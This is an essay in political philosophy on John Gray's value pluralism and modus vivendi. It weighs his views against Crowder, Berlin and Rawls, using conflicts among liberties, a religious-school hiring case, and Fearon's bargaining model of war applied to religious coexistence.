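Crowder's argument is weaker at a later step, where he concludes that a society should make room for as many goods as possible. A school that teaches thirty subjects is not obviously better than one that teaches eight very well. A pluralist could ask what justifies Crowder's preference for breadth over depth.

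Gray had already given most of his answer in 1995. He agrees with Raz that liberalism is itself "a whole way of life", not only a set of political principles or institutions. A liberal state treats religion and custom as private associations that individuals may join or leave. Gray says this denies legal recognition to communities that want it. A convent whose vows the law enforces is a different institution from one that a nun can leave whenever she likes. Liberals will usually prefer the second, but Gray argues that they cannot have both. He thinks human beings can flourish in more ways than liberal societies can accommodate.

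*Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism* gives Gray some support. It describes Crowder's liberalism, in Crowder's own terms, as perfectionist rather than neutralist, meaning it favours some ideals of life over others. If the framework favours autonomous people, it is not equally open to everybody. The essay also points out that many citizens believe in one best way to live, and so will not accept a public philosophy that denies this. Gray has a similar problem because he thinks pluralism is true for everyone, which is why some critics call his own theory universalist.

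Gray's case against autonomy is less successful. Raz thinks autonomy matters especially in societies where people often change jobs and homes. Gray answers that Asian immigrants whose traditions do not prize autonomy seem to do at least as well as most other people in the liberal societies where they settle. This may show that people can live well without valuing autonomy. But these immigrants live under liberal laws, so the example also supports Crowder's claim that liberalism has room for many ways of life.

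Gray did not give way. In his 2006 reply to his critics, Gray still denied that value pluralism supports the universal claims of liberalism.

Crowder seems right about what happens within a single country. Regime A will usually contain more ways of life than regime B, even if some of them change when their members are free to leave. Gray's argument is stronger when we consider the whole world. If every country adopted A, any way of life that depended on B would disappear, and the world might become less varied. Crowder says that we should neglect a good only for a good reason, which gives a pluralist some reason to care about variety both within countries and across the world.

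### From "not uniquely best" to "equally legitimate"

Suppose Gray is right that nobody can rank A and B. Then A is not uniquely best, but it does not follow that both governments have a right to rule. Neither career is better for the woman who could be a lawyer or a clarinettist, but this does not entitle her father to force her into law. Similarly, a woman in regime B might agree that her community's customs are as good as any others and still object when the police make her follow them.

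Liberals have often turned this objection into an argument for liberty. If no ranking of goods is rationally superior, they say, a state can never have a sufficient reason to impose one on its citizens. Gray replies, in a passage from *Isaiah Berlin* that Polanowska-Sygulska quotes, that an illiberal regime only has to claim that its ranking belongs to a worthwhile way of life that could not survive without it. The regime does not have to claim that the ranking is uniquely rational, or even better than others.

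This shows that the rulers of B can be consistent pluralists, but it does not explain why the woman in B must help preserve a way of life she wants to leave. Her neighbours may have good reasons to want it to survive, but those are not obviously reasons for her to help preserve it.

Pluralism alone doesn't prove that she should be free to leave, either. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, written against the American liberal pluralist William Galston, argues that incommensurability is not a reason for toleration or freedom of choice. That seems correct. If two lives are incommensurable, we know that neither is better, but we don't know who should choose between them. A liberal who thinks the woman herself should choose needs another premise, perhaps about respect for persons, and so does Gray if he thinks her community may choose for her.

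Berlin's view changed when he thought about Gray's example of an illiberal culture that does not claim to be right for everybody. In conversations with Polanowska-Sygulska in 1995, he first replied that its members would have to take a liberal attitude to the rest of the world to be pluralists. This reply is weak because a government can leave its neighbours alone and still oppress its own people. She then reminded him of Machiavelli, whom he had interpreted as a forerunner of pluralism but who was not a liberal.

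By 1997 Berlin had given up the claim that pluralism and liberalism are logically connected. In a letter to Polanowska-Sygulska he wrote that Gray was "perfectly right in saying that there is no logical nexus" between them. He still thought there was a psychological connection, because people who learn to understand strange ways of life tend to become less hostile to them. He also believed that only a liberal society could practise toleration fully.

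Polanowska-Sygulska accepts that Gray has shown a pluralist need not be a liberal. But she thinks he goes too far when he treats the two doctrines as rivals, because a person can hold both. Raz, for example, is a pluralist who defends liberalism without claiming that it is right for every society. Her criticism is fair if liberalism means a set of institutions or a local way of life. But Gray often uses the word for a theory that claims universal authority, and that theory does conflict with pluralism.

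Gordon suggests in The Mises Review that a liberal could accept everything Gray says about plural values and still work for the adoption of liberalism everywhere. Such a liberal would say that his system is as good as any other and that he prefers it. A Dane could consistently take this view and try to persuade Singaporeans to adopt Danish press laws. But if they refuse, she cannot tell them on this basis that they are mistaken, so she has given up the claim to universal authority that Gray attacks.

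Liberals cannot conclude that B is illegitimate just because it is illiberal. Gray, however, still needs a separate account of legitimacy, since B does not become legitimate just because nobody can show that A is better. Some critics think that any decent modus vivendi would turn out to be liberal under such an account, but the argument from plural values does not settle this.

### Can a society's history give it reasons to rank?

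Even if no ranking of values holds in every case, there may be good reasons for one in a particular case. Crowder takes an example from *Pluralism and Liberalism* (Berlin and Williams 1994), a reply to his early criticism. A judge at a trial should put justice before loyalty, while a parent at her child's football match should do the opposite. Neither needs a general theory about which value matters more.

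Gray says something similar about regimes. He thinks a liberal civil society is the only realistic option for the United States, with its individualist traditions and mixture of cultures, and that liberal institutions also suit France and Australia. It is hard to see how he could say this if every choice between incommensurable goods were groundless, as he had described radical choice. His later view, that there can be good reasons to prefer one such good to another, fits these cases better.

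Some local reasons concern the harm that changing regimes would do. Americans have built churches, newspapers and businesses on the assumption that the government will mostly leave them alone, and a move from A to B would damage many of these. Other local reasons come from recent events. After a civil war, people may sensibly care more about order than they did before, and less about some freedoms that a peaceful country can easily allow. Both kinds of reason support a regime here and now without showing that it would be better somewhere else.

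However, people who share a history often disagree about what it supports. As Rodríguez-Fontenla explains, Gray criticises Oakeshott for thinking that a return to tradition could settle dilemmas that reason cannot. An American who appeals to tradition still has to choose between the tradition of the slaveholders and that of the abolitionists.

Crowder also objects that if only a liberal tradition can justify liberalism, then liberals can recommend human rights only where people already accept them, and so where the recommendation is least needed. Liberals will certainly dislike this result, but it could still be true.

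Crowder therefore turns from national culture to the wider context of modern life. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that liberalism makes sense only under modern conditions but is the only legitimate form of politics under those conditions. Crowder strengthens this with work by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who argues that scientific and industrial progress makes it easier for people to meet their material needs, and that they then begin to value freedom above security and autonomy above authority. If this is right, most societies either have a local reason to prefer A or will acquire one as they grow richer.

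Gray once held a view close to this. He argued that nearly every modern society needs what he called civil society, with private property, the rule of law and independent institutions, for peace and prosperity. He counted Singapore and Hong Kong as civil societies, so he did not mean that every country should become a liberal democracy. Gray dropped the view in *Enlightenment's Wake* because he had come to think that countries could modernise without Western institutions, and that divided societies might live more peacefully if the law gave rights to communities rather than individuals.

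Crowder replies, following Welzel, that the East Asian model is probably a transitional phase. This reply is odd in an article that criticises Hegelian philosophers for claiming to know where history is going, although researchers can at least test Welzel's prediction with surveys. If people in rich countries come to care more about freedom, this does not prove that their new ranking of values is better than the old one. It would still give their governments a practical reason to allow more liberty, because people who want freedom and cannot get it are harder to govern peacefully.

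## The argument from conflicts among liberties

Gray's second argument concerns the decisions that citizens of a liberal state must make about which liberties the law should protect and what to do when two of them conflict. They would face these decisions even if every country came to prefer liberal government. The argument therefore does not depend on incommensurability between whole regimes, and someone who thinks liberal government is the best kind could accept it.

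Gray replied to the defenders of neutral rights that nobody can apply a right without deciding which interests it protects. When these interests conflict, as they often do, the rights conflict too. In a passage that Rossi quotes, Gray says we cannot settle such conflicts "unless we can give weights to the interests they protect and promote". Reasonable people disagree about the weights, so Gray concludes that no theory of rights can specify one correct liberal constitution.

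In *What Comes After Liberalism*, the magazine editor Nathan Gardels reports a conversation from some twenty years earlier in which Gray gave two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that people with different ideals disagree about what our interests are. A devout father may think his daughter's main interest is in salvation, while her teacher thinks it is in learning to make up her own mind. The second is that people who agree about our interests can still disagree about which should come first. For example, a patient has an interest in keeping her medical records private and in letting researchers use them to find a cure.

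The conclusion is too strong, because disagreement does not prove that there is no correct answer. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard legal cases usually have one. Gray could more safely claim that no theory can specify a constitution that every reasonable person must accept as correct. Even this weaker claim is a serious problem for liberals who want to justify the law to the citizens who lose by it.

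### Hart's criticism and Rawls's reply

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave each person an equal right to "the most extensive total system" of basic liberties that everyone could have together. The phrase suggests that we can measure liberty and choose the system with the most of it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised this formulation in a 1973 review article. Rawls had used the example of rules of debate, which stop people from interrupting so that everyone can be heard. Hart replied that these rules replace one liberty with another that is more worth having, rather than giving speakers more liberty.

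Other cases are harder, such as a law that lets walkers cross private fields. The walkers gain freedom of movement, and the farmers lose some control over their land. Nobody can say whether the law increases liberty overall without deciding how much each liberty matters. Rawls had also suggested adjusting the liberties to suit the rational interests of a representative equal citizen. But this citizen could be a walker or a farmer, and Hart thought Rawls had not described the citizen's interests clearly enough.

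Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, replaced the "most extensive total system" with "a fully adequate scheme" of equal basic liberties, and denied that the scheme should maximise anything. He specified the liberties by a list: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties and freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that belong to the rule of law. The state may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of another, never for prosperity or high culture.

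A scheme is fully adequate if it gives all citizens the social conditions they need to develop and use two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. A liberty's significance increases with how much citizens need it to use these powers.

This criterion settles some cases. A state must not make it a crime to defame the government, because citizens cannot judge their institutions without free discussion. It may let private people sue for libel, because lies about a neighbour do not help anyone judge the constitution.

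Rawls also says each liberty has a "central range of application", which the law must protect. The law may regulate a liberty outside that range, for example by setting times and places for demonstrations. He thinks a constitution can protect all the central ranges at once, but he bases this on the experience of democracies and does not claim to derive it from his idea of the person.

### Does the new wording answer Gray?

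Rawls's revision is a good answer to the complaint that liberty cannot be measured, since he no longer tries to measure it. He also imagines delegates choosing from several just constitutions, and he lets the choice between public and private ownership of factories depend on each country's traditions and circumstances. Rawls had therefore already accepted much of Gray's conclusion.

They still disagree about the basic liberties themselves. Nickel (1994), in *Rethinking Rawls's Theory of Liberty and Rights*, is sympathetic to Rawls but calls his list "a very imprecise one". The list omits privacy, family life and parents' control over their children's education, although most bills of rights mention them. Hart had already asked where sexual freedom and the use of alcohol and drugs belonged.

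Nickel suggests that the liberty of the person could include some of these liberties, and that other rights protect many liberties indirectly. A man who wants to dress as Tarzan in public needs no special right if the police cannot arrest him arbitrarily and bystanders cannot beat him up. But these protections would not help him if parliament passed a law against Tarzan suits. Rawls could add more liberties to the list, but he warns that a longer list would weaken the most essential ones and bring back the balancing he hoped to avoid.

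The distinction between regulating a liberty and restricting it causes a similar difficulty. Britain, Canada and most European countries have laws against racist speech. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Gray says that such laws "do not regulate speech. They curb it." Rawls thinks the state must not restrict the content of political speech, so he could say that all these countries violate a basic liberty. Or he could treat racist speech like the "fighting words" that he thinks the law may punish in some circumstances. To choose, he would need to judge how much such speech harms its targets and how much democratic debate would lose without it. Gray seems right that no list of liberties can make this judgement unnecessary.

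Rawls admits that his two moral powers belong to a recognisably liberal conception of the person, and says he is looking for ideas already present in the culture of modern democracies. Someone who thinks the best life consists in obeying revealed law may not care much about being able to revise her view of the good. Even people who do care about this can disagree about how much protection is adequate. Rawls's revision is therefore a better reply to Hart than to Gray.

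### A religious school that refuses to hire gay staff

In the conversation with Gardels, Gray gives the example of religious schools that want to choose their own staff and gay people who want protection from discrimination. Suppose a Catholic school rejects a well-qualified maths teacher because he is married to a man.

The school can appeal to freedom of religion and freedom of association, and the parents to their freedom to choose how their children are educated. Behind these liberties is an interest in passing on a faith, which may be easier if the adults at the school live by it. The teacher can appeal to freedom from discrimination, freedom of occupation and freedom to marry. He has an interest in earning a living, living openly and having the same standing as other citizens. Some of the pupils will be gay too, and they have an interest in not growing up with the idea that people like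 them are unfit to teach.

Parliament could let religious schools apply religious standards to every post. Parents would then keep the kind of school they chose, but gay teachers would lose jobs or have to hide their marriages. This harm would be much greater in a district where churches run most of the schools.

Alternatively, parliament could forbid discrimination except in posts that involve religious teaching or leadership, such as the chaplain's. The maths teacher would then have a fair chance, but the school would have to employ people whose lives contradict its doctrine. Officials would also have to decide which posts are religious. A head teacher may say that every adult in a Catholic school is an example of the faith to its pupils, and a secular tribunal is not well placed to judge whether she is right about Catholicism.

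Liberals could reasonably support either law, and it is hard to see how Rawls could rule one of them out. He puts the internal life of religious associations in the central range of liberty of conscience. He also says that denying people freedom of occupation violates the liberty of the person. But the requirement that positions be open to all under fair equality of opportunity comes from his second principle of justice, which always gives way to the basic liberties. If the teacher's claim falls only under that principle, the school wins, however much this harms him. If it falls under the basic liberties, two of them conflict. Nickel leaves aside whether freedom from discrimination belongs on the list of basic liberties.

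A follower of Rawls could say that the central range of religious freedom covers priests but not maths teachers, or that freedom of occupation doesn't include a job at every school. Either answer would remove the conflict. Gray objects that people who redescribe liberties until they fit together are deleting some of them and disregarding the interests those liberties were meant to serve. This is too strong as a general claim, because nobody loses much if freedom of speech excludes blackmail. But in the school case, either the parents or the teacher would lose something that matters a great deal to them, and redescribing the liberties would only hide that loss.

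### Parliaments and courts

Gray thinks that parliaments should usually settle conflicts among liberties. Judges have to weigh the same interests as legislators, but they present the result as a finding about fundamental rights. He argues that political disputes do not become easier when courts take them over. If judges decide whether abortion is legal, the parties will fight over who becomes a judge. He also thinks the rule of law itself depends on a political settlement, so courts cannot create the agreement their authority depends on.

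His other reason is that a court's ruling is hard to change, whereas legislators can renegotiate a compromise, and different places can adopt different ones. Parliament might allow only schools that take no public money to apply religious standards to every post, and agree to review the law after five years. Courts can look for a balance too, but a judge who finds that the teacher has a right to equal treatment cannot easily enforce only part of that right.

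Recent American experience gives Gray only partial support. In 2022 the Supreme Court returned abortion to the state legislatures. State laws now differ widely, as he would want, but Americans still fight about abortion, both in and out of court.

The most serious objection to legislative compromise is that it may sacrifice people with little power. A government that is a few votes short could win over a religious party by letting its schools reject gay applicants for every post. The government and the party would both be satisfied, but gay teachers would be shut out of jobs at those schools. The sect in Prospect that wants to deprive its girls of an education is a worse case, because the girls cannot vote. Rawls says that people denied basic liberties will feel resentment or humiliation, and that cooperation based on mutual respect then becomes impossible. He therefore wants explicit constitutional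 protection for conscience and association, and allows for judicial review.

But courts have often failed unpopular minorities. Rawls notes that the US Supreme Court ruled in *Gitlow* (1925) that states could punish people for advocating revolution, and did not properly reverse this until 1969. He also says the Sedition Act of 1798 caused so much resentment that nobody revived the crime of seditious libel after the act lapsed in 1801. The Court did not declare that act unconstitutional until 1964. Rawls is too kind to American legislators here, because Congress passed another Sedition Act in 1918, which punished abusive language about the form of government. The Court upheld convictions under it, and Congress repealed it soon after the First World War.

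This history does not show that either institution reliably protects minorities. Who the minority is in the school case is also unclear, since in a mostly secular country an Orthodox Jewish school may need a court's protection as much as a gay teacher does. Gray's preference for compromise seems most reasonable when both sides have enough votes to bargain with and could live with a partial defeat. It is much less attractive when those who stand to lose have no votes.

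Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, objects that peaceful coexistence is as contested as rights, since what one group regards as coexistence another will regard as intrusion. The parents might regard a law that made them accept the maths teacher as an intrusion, and the teacher might say the same about a law that let the school reject him. Gray could reply that the two sides don't need to agree on what coexistence means, as long as they can find terms that both will keep. This is a good reply if both want to bargain, but Hausheer also mentions the warrior who would rather dominate or go down fighting.

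### From liberal to non-liberal regimes

Conflicts among liberties give us good reason to expect liberal constitutions to differ. Britain can ban racist speech that the United States permits, and both countries can still be liberal. According to The New York Review of Books, Gray also thinks that the United States should relax its drug laws and that Japan should not.

Gray goes further with the example of Singapore, where he says people may practise any religion but may not try to convert others. He says this may partly explain why Singapore has had less religious strife than some liberal countries. The example is inaccurate, because Article 15 of Singapore's constitution gives people the right to propagate their religion, although the government can restrain preachers who stir up hostility between religious groups. Singaporeans do not have full freedom of worship either, since the government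 banned the Jehovah's Witnesses in 1972. Even if Gray were right about the law, a ban on missionaries might be a way to settle a conflict between the freedom to preach and the freedom to be left alone. A liberal could think it a bad settlement without thinking that it made the whole regime illiberal.

A government that closes newspapers because it values social harmony above criticism is putting another good ahead of liberty, rather than one liberty ahead of another. Conflicts among liberties do not justify that. To defend such a government, Gray must return to his argument from plural values or explain how a regime can be legitimate without the usual liberal rights.

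Gray says that human rights can be respected in "a variety of regimes, liberal and otherwise". The hostile review *Shades of Gray* quotes this as a sign that he won't defend liberal government against its enemies. Rossi reaches a similar conclusion from Gray's account of modus vivendi, arguing that if a regime only has to keep the peace and protect basic rights, Gray cannot object to people who want to replace a liberal regime with a non-liberal one that does the same.

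This consequence comes from Gray's standard of legitimacy. A liberal could accept everything he says about the school, including that there are several good ways to settle the dispute, and still think every government must give great weight to the liberties of the people involved.

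## What a modus vivendi is and whether it can last

Gray's hopes for coexistence depend on people keeping to compromises, such as one over the Catholic school and the gay teacher, while they continue to disagree. He calls such an arrangement a modus vivendi, Latin for "way of living", but political philosophers use the phrase in different ways.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Sensible negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure that both states know this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties, but would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. Citizens of a country have a modus vivendi when they accept its institutions only because their personal or group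 interests happen to converge.

Horton defines the term more broadly, as a practical accommodation that people accept for a mixture of reasons. Self-interest is usually one of them, but people may also act from caution, religious belief or a moral principle they share with their opponents. The arrangement is nobody's first choice, and some may give up much more than others. It must not rest on serious direct threats, because Horton thinks these are the basis of tyranny. He is more interested in lasting institutions, such as a constitution, than in the settlement of a single dispute.

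A Protestant draper in a religiously mixed town in 1600 might put up with his Catholic neighbours because they buy his cloth, because he remembers the last riot, and because he thinks Christ told him to love them. He would clearly be party to a modus vivendi on Horton's definition, but on Rawls's definition only if the first two reasons were the ones that counted. Because Rawls defines a modus vivendi by the motives that depend most on who is stronger, he can easily show that it is fragile.

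### Truces, surrenders and other arrangements

In 1609 Spain and the Dutch Republic agreed to a twelve-year truce. It suspended the fighting but gave them no settled way of living together afterwards, and in 1621 they went back to war. A modus vivendi may also break down, but the parties do not plan from the beginning to resume the war.

A surrender can bring a more lasting peace than a truce. In 1628 the Protestants of La Rochelle surrendered to the French king after a siege that had starved most of the town. They accepted his terms in the sense that they preferred them to starvation, but they had nothing left to bargain with. Horton would not call this a modus vivendi, because the king imposed his terms by force.

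In a principled compromise, people give something up because they think the other side's claim deserves respect. When Britain introduced conscription in 1916, Parliament let men apply for exemption on grounds of conscience. The objectors were too few to stop the war effort, so fear of them can hardly explain the concession. Some political theorists distinguish sharply between compromises and bargains, but Horton counts both as forms of modus vivendi. Rawls would have to exclude the 1916 exemption, at least if Parliament acted on moral grounds.

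The parties to an overlapping consensus believe their shared principles are right, rather than merely putting up with them. Rawls imagines a society with three groups. Religious believers support freedom of worship because they think faith must be free. Followers of Kant or Mill support it because they value autonomy or individuality. The remaining citizens have no general philosophy but think political values such as fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three groups reach the same principles of justice from different starting points.

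The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe agrees with Gray that political conflict will not end, but she thinks democracies need more of it in the open. If Labour and the Conservatives disagree about who should own the railways, for example, they should offer voters a real choice and try to defeat each other, while accepting each other's right to take part. Mouffe calls this agonism. She fears that when the main parties hide their differences, voters will turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. Horton says theorists of modus vivendi, by contrast, see conflict as normal but also as a possible danger that society has to control.

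His contrast is a little too simple, because Mouffe wants to contain conflict as well. The adversaries in her theory share a commitment to liberty and equality for all, though they interpret it in opposed ways. A modus vivendi requires less agreement than this, since a king's Catholic and Protestant subjects could live together peacefully even if none of them believed in equality.

### Toleration between groups that would rather win

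Rawls uses the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century to explain why he thinks a modus vivendi is unstable. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. When neither side could win, they might tolerate each other to avoid a ruinous war. But if either side became much stronger, it would have no reason to continue tolerating the other, and by its own beliefs it would have a duty to stop.

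This suggests testing any agreement by asking whether each group would still support it after becoming strong enough to impose its own terms. Members of an overlapping consensus would, because they never supported its principles for their own advantage. Rawls does not require everybody to pass this test, since a few people who would persecute their neighbours given the chance do little harm while they are a small minority with no prospect of power.

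French history gives Rawls some support. In 1598 Henry IV ended decades of religious war by allowing the Huguenots, the French Protestants, to worship in certain places and keep garrisons in many fortified towns. The crown abolished the garrisons after the fall of La Rochelle, and in 1685 Louis XIV abolished the right to worship as well. As Rawls would expect, the Huguenots lost their toleration after they lost their military power, but the two losses were fifty-six years apart. Although the crown restricted Protestant rights further for much of that time, a balance of force cannot explain why it left any of them in place for so long.

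### From modus vivendi to moral agreement

Rawls thought that a society with a modus vivendi could develop an overlapping consensus. He describes how in the 1987 article, and in *Political Liberalism* he adds a middle stage, which he calls a constitutional consensus.

At first, people accept liberal principles reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil strife. Rawls thinks they can come to value these principles for themselves because most people's religious and moral views are fairly loose. A churchgoer may never have considered whether her faith requires freedom of worship, merely permits it or rules it out. She can come to value that freedom because she sees that it has kept the peace. If she later discovers that it conflicts with her church's teaching, she may revise her religious views rather than her political ones.

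Rawls also thinks that liberal institutions encourage this attachment. They take basic rights out of ordinary politics, so nobody has to fear losing them at the next election. Officials defend their decisions with common sense and uncontroversial science, which their opponents can check. People who regularly compromise get better at it, and they learn to trust those who visibly do their part.

In a constitutional consensus, citizens agree on democratic procedures and some basic rights, but not on everything these rights imply. Ferrara (2018) says in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* that this is the best description of existing democracies. For example, American judges all accept equal protection of the laws but disagree about what it requires.

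Rawls thinks a constitutional consensus will tend to deepen. A party that wants a majority has to persuade people outside its own church or movement, so it needs arguments they can accept. Judges and legislators also face new questions that the agreement does not cover. Over time they may develop shared ideas about justice and about citizens as free and equal, and these can become the focus of an overlapping consensus. Rawls suggests that after years of fair dealing with neighbours of another faith, people find it hard to think that those neighbours are going to hell.

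The Catholic Church changed in roughly this way. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the view that everyone is free to profess the religion he thinks true. In 1965, after many Catholics had spent generations under liberal constitutions, the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right.

But Rawls makes the move from a modus vivendi to an overlapping consensus shorter by assuming that people accept liberal principles from the start. If Catholics and Protestants divided a country between them and each suppressed the other faith in its own territory, they would have little practice in living together. Their modus vivendi could last for centuries without bringing them any closer to an overlapping consensus.

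Rawls's account also weakens his own objection. In that account, a modus vivendi has to last several generations before people can grow attached to it for moral reasons, so he cannot hold that such arrangements always collapse quickly. His claim must be that nobody can rely on them to last.

### A model of bargaining and war

The political scientist James Fearon's model of bargaining between states makes Rawls's objection more exact. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational governments ever fight, when war is costly and they could agree beforehand on terms that both would prefer. The same reasoning can apply to two religious groups in one country.

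Suppose that groups A and B are dividing all the public offices, which together have a value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and each side loses c through the fighting. A can therefore expect p − c from a fight, and B can expect 1 − p − c. If they settle peacefully, A gets a share s and B gets 1 − s. A accepts when s is at least p − c. B accepts when 1 − s is at least 1 − p − c, which means that s is at most p + c. Both sides accept any share that satisfies

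p − c ≤ s ≤ p + c.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, but each could pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Each expects $30 from a fight, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The table below starts with this case and then shows what happens when A becomes stronger or fighting costs more. A's share can never be more than 1.

| Cost to each side (c) | A's chance of winning (p) | Shares for A that both accept | Does an even split hold? |
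|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.0 | Yes |

When fighting subtracts 0.2 from what each group can expect, the groups behave as Rawls predicts. They can share the offices equally while they are equally strong, but once A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, it expects 0.6 from a fight, more than the half it has. If fighting subtracts 0.4 instead, A expects only 0.4 at the same chance of winning, so it does better by keeping the even split, although it would probably win.

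When the even split fails, both sides would still prefer some other division to war. Fearon proves that such a division always exists if the parties know the true odds, do not enjoy gambling and can divide what they are fighting over. A change in power can therefore make the old terms unacceptable while peace remains possible.

Ferrara argues that a modus vivendi can be stable only when the parties have roughly equal power and stakes. In the model, unequal groups can have a stable peace on unequal terms, so his condition is too strong. We may think those terms unfair, but that is a separate objection from saying the peace is unstable.

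Lebanon shows how a change in relative strength can undermine the terms of a modus vivendi. From 1943 its parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims, in line with the 1932 census. By the 1970s Muslims were almost certainly the majority, and many wanted a larger share of power. A civil war began in 1975, and the 1989 agreement that helped to end it gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. The war had other causes, including the presence of armed Palestinian groups, but the old ratio was one of the main grievances.

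Fearon explains why groups may go to war even if they can renegotiate whenever their strength changes. Suppose A and B are quarrelling over ten years of revenue, worth 1 a year, and a war would cost each of them 2. They are equally strong now, but after a year A's chance of winning will rise to 0.8. B would then expect 0.2 × 9 − 2 = −0.2 from a war, so A could take all the remaining revenue without B resisting. Even if A gives B all of the first year's revenue, B gets only 1 from keeping the peace. B does better by fighting immediately, which gives it an expected 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

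Group A, which is gaining power, would like to promise moderation, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Even if B does not expect A to attack, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way. Rawls worries about what a group will do after it becomes dominant, but on Fearon's account, conflict may start earlier, when the group's rivals see its dominance coming.

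The model fits religious conflict imperfectly. If each side expects God's help and puts its chance of winning at 0.8, both will demand at least 0.6 of the offices, and no division can satisfy both. Some believers will also say that nobody can divide the true faith. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible, since people can take turns or trade one issue against another. In Biberach in southern Germany, Catholics and Protestants have shared a parish church since the sixteenth century by holding their services at different times. This settled the use of the building, but it would not have satisfied someone who thought the other service should not take place at all.

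### Reasons to keep the terms when power shifts

The cost c in Fearon's model is the cost of fighting relative to what the parties would gain by winning. If Catholics come to care less about converting Protestants by force, c rises even though a war would kill just as many people. Friendship, trade and religious scruples can also raise c. The mixed motives Horton describes therefore help to explain how an even split might survive a change in the parties' relative power.

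The difference between a modus vivendi and an overlapping consensus then looks more gradual than Rawls suggests. The draper who can no longer believe that his neighbours are damned has less to gain from defeating them, whether or not he accepts any principle of justice. But if Protestants were certain to win with almost no losses, he might stop supporting toleration, while someone who thinks toleration is fair would continue to support it. Ferrara accuses Gray of overlooking this difference because Gray refuses to separate reasons of principle from reasons of prudence. Horton's account is less open to the objection, since he allows that some people may accept a modus vivendi for moral reasons.

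Heavy losses from war do not by themselves protect the weaker side. When c is 0.4 and p is 0.8, A would rather keep half than start a war. But B's expected payoff from war is negative, so A could seize more offices and leave B to decide whether to fight. The even split is safer if A cannot change it without openly breaking the rules.

Institutions can make this kind of quiet seizure harder. The Belgian constitution requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister, although Dutch speakers are the majority. Dutch-speaking politicians cannot change this rule just by winning an election, because a constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds majority and therefore some French-speaking votes. Courts and police can also enforce a bargain, which no authority can do between Fearon's sovereign states, but they are less useful if one group controls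 them. Institutions can be too rigid, as Lebanon's fixed ratio of seats was. Horton expects a long-lived modus vivendi to change more or less substantially as circumstances change.

People also keep to terms out of habit. Parties in the model recalculate their chances whenever the odds change, but someone who has lived beside Catholics all her life does not usually wonder whether Protestants could now defeat them. Rawls lists custom and the wish to do what is normally done among the reasons people support their institutions. Habit probably protects the arrangement well against slow changes in power, which few people notice. It is less reliable when a popular leader tells the majority that it no longer needs to put up with the minority.

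A moral consensus can break down too. Rawls says it will survive changes in power "so long as the three views are affirmed and not revised". But people do revise their views. The Catholic Church came to accept religious freedom over about a century, and another religion could move in the opposite direction. Rawls also compares tolerance and fairness to capital, which people build up slowly and which loses value unless they keep renewing it.

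This reply shows that no agreement is permanently safe, but not that the two kinds of agreement are equally safe. A modus vivendi is also vulnerable to changes of belief, because people who become more eager to win will accept greater losses in war. A moral consensus, where citizens already have one, gives them an additional reason to keep the peace, and Rawls is right to value it.

Many societies have no such consensus, and Rawls admits that it is often impossible until firmly held beliefs change. Some defenders of modus vivendi suggest that trying to create a consensus may itself endanger the peace. Fossen (2017), in *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract*, replies that they have done little to make this plausible. That seems fair as a general criticism, although a campaign for agreement about justice could restart the conflict in a country that has just had a civil war.

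### Can people bargain in the shadow of war without threats?

Horton excludes threats that he describes as "fundamentally coercive in intent". This makes his definition hard to combine with Fearon's model, in which the shares each side will accept always depend on what each could get by fighting. If the mere prospect of conflict counted as a threat, very few agreements between enemies would qualify as a modus vivendi.

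Horton cannot mean this, because he says political institutions partly reflect relative balances of power. He seems to be distinguishing between people who fear a war that would hurt everyone and people who give in to another's threats. When p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, each group expects only 0.3 from a fight. They may share the offices equally because they dread a war, without either group bullying the other.

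When p rises to 0.8, B expects to gain nothing by fighting and would accept any terms, even those that give it no offices. Both sides still prefer this outcome to war, but it looks like the surrender of La Rochelle. A bargain can therefore satisfy Fearon's condition without being a modus vivendi in Horton's sense, since Horton expects each party to get something it wants.

Horton's exclusion also helps answer an objection Ferrara makes to Gray. Ferrara says that on Gray's account, the Assad regime, Islamic State and an offshoot of al-Qaeda could have had a modus vivendi in Syria basically no different from the one among French citizens. Horton could reply that a deal between armed groups might end the fighting among them, but it would not be a modus vivendi with the people they terrorised. That reply leaves open whose acceptance a regime needs to be legitimate.

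Other cases are harder. Suppose A has grown stronger and wants 60 percent of the offices instead of half. Its leaders would plainly be making a direct threat if they said they would burn B's part of the city unless B agreed. But B would understand them just as well if they said nothing while their militia drilled in the main square. It would be strange if the second bargain passed Horton's test only because A's leaders were more discreet.

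A better test is whether A is creating the danger in order to get better terms. If two groups both fear riots that neither can control, they can bargain about how to prevent them without threatening each other. A group whose own militia is the danger cannot claim to be doing that. But even this test may require a judgement about what each side was entitled to beforehand. If B got its half by driving A's grandparents out of office, A may say that it is only asking for what was taken from it. Horton thinks that philosophers cannot work out the terms of a modus vivendi in advance, yet he may need some moral standard to decide which demands are coercive.

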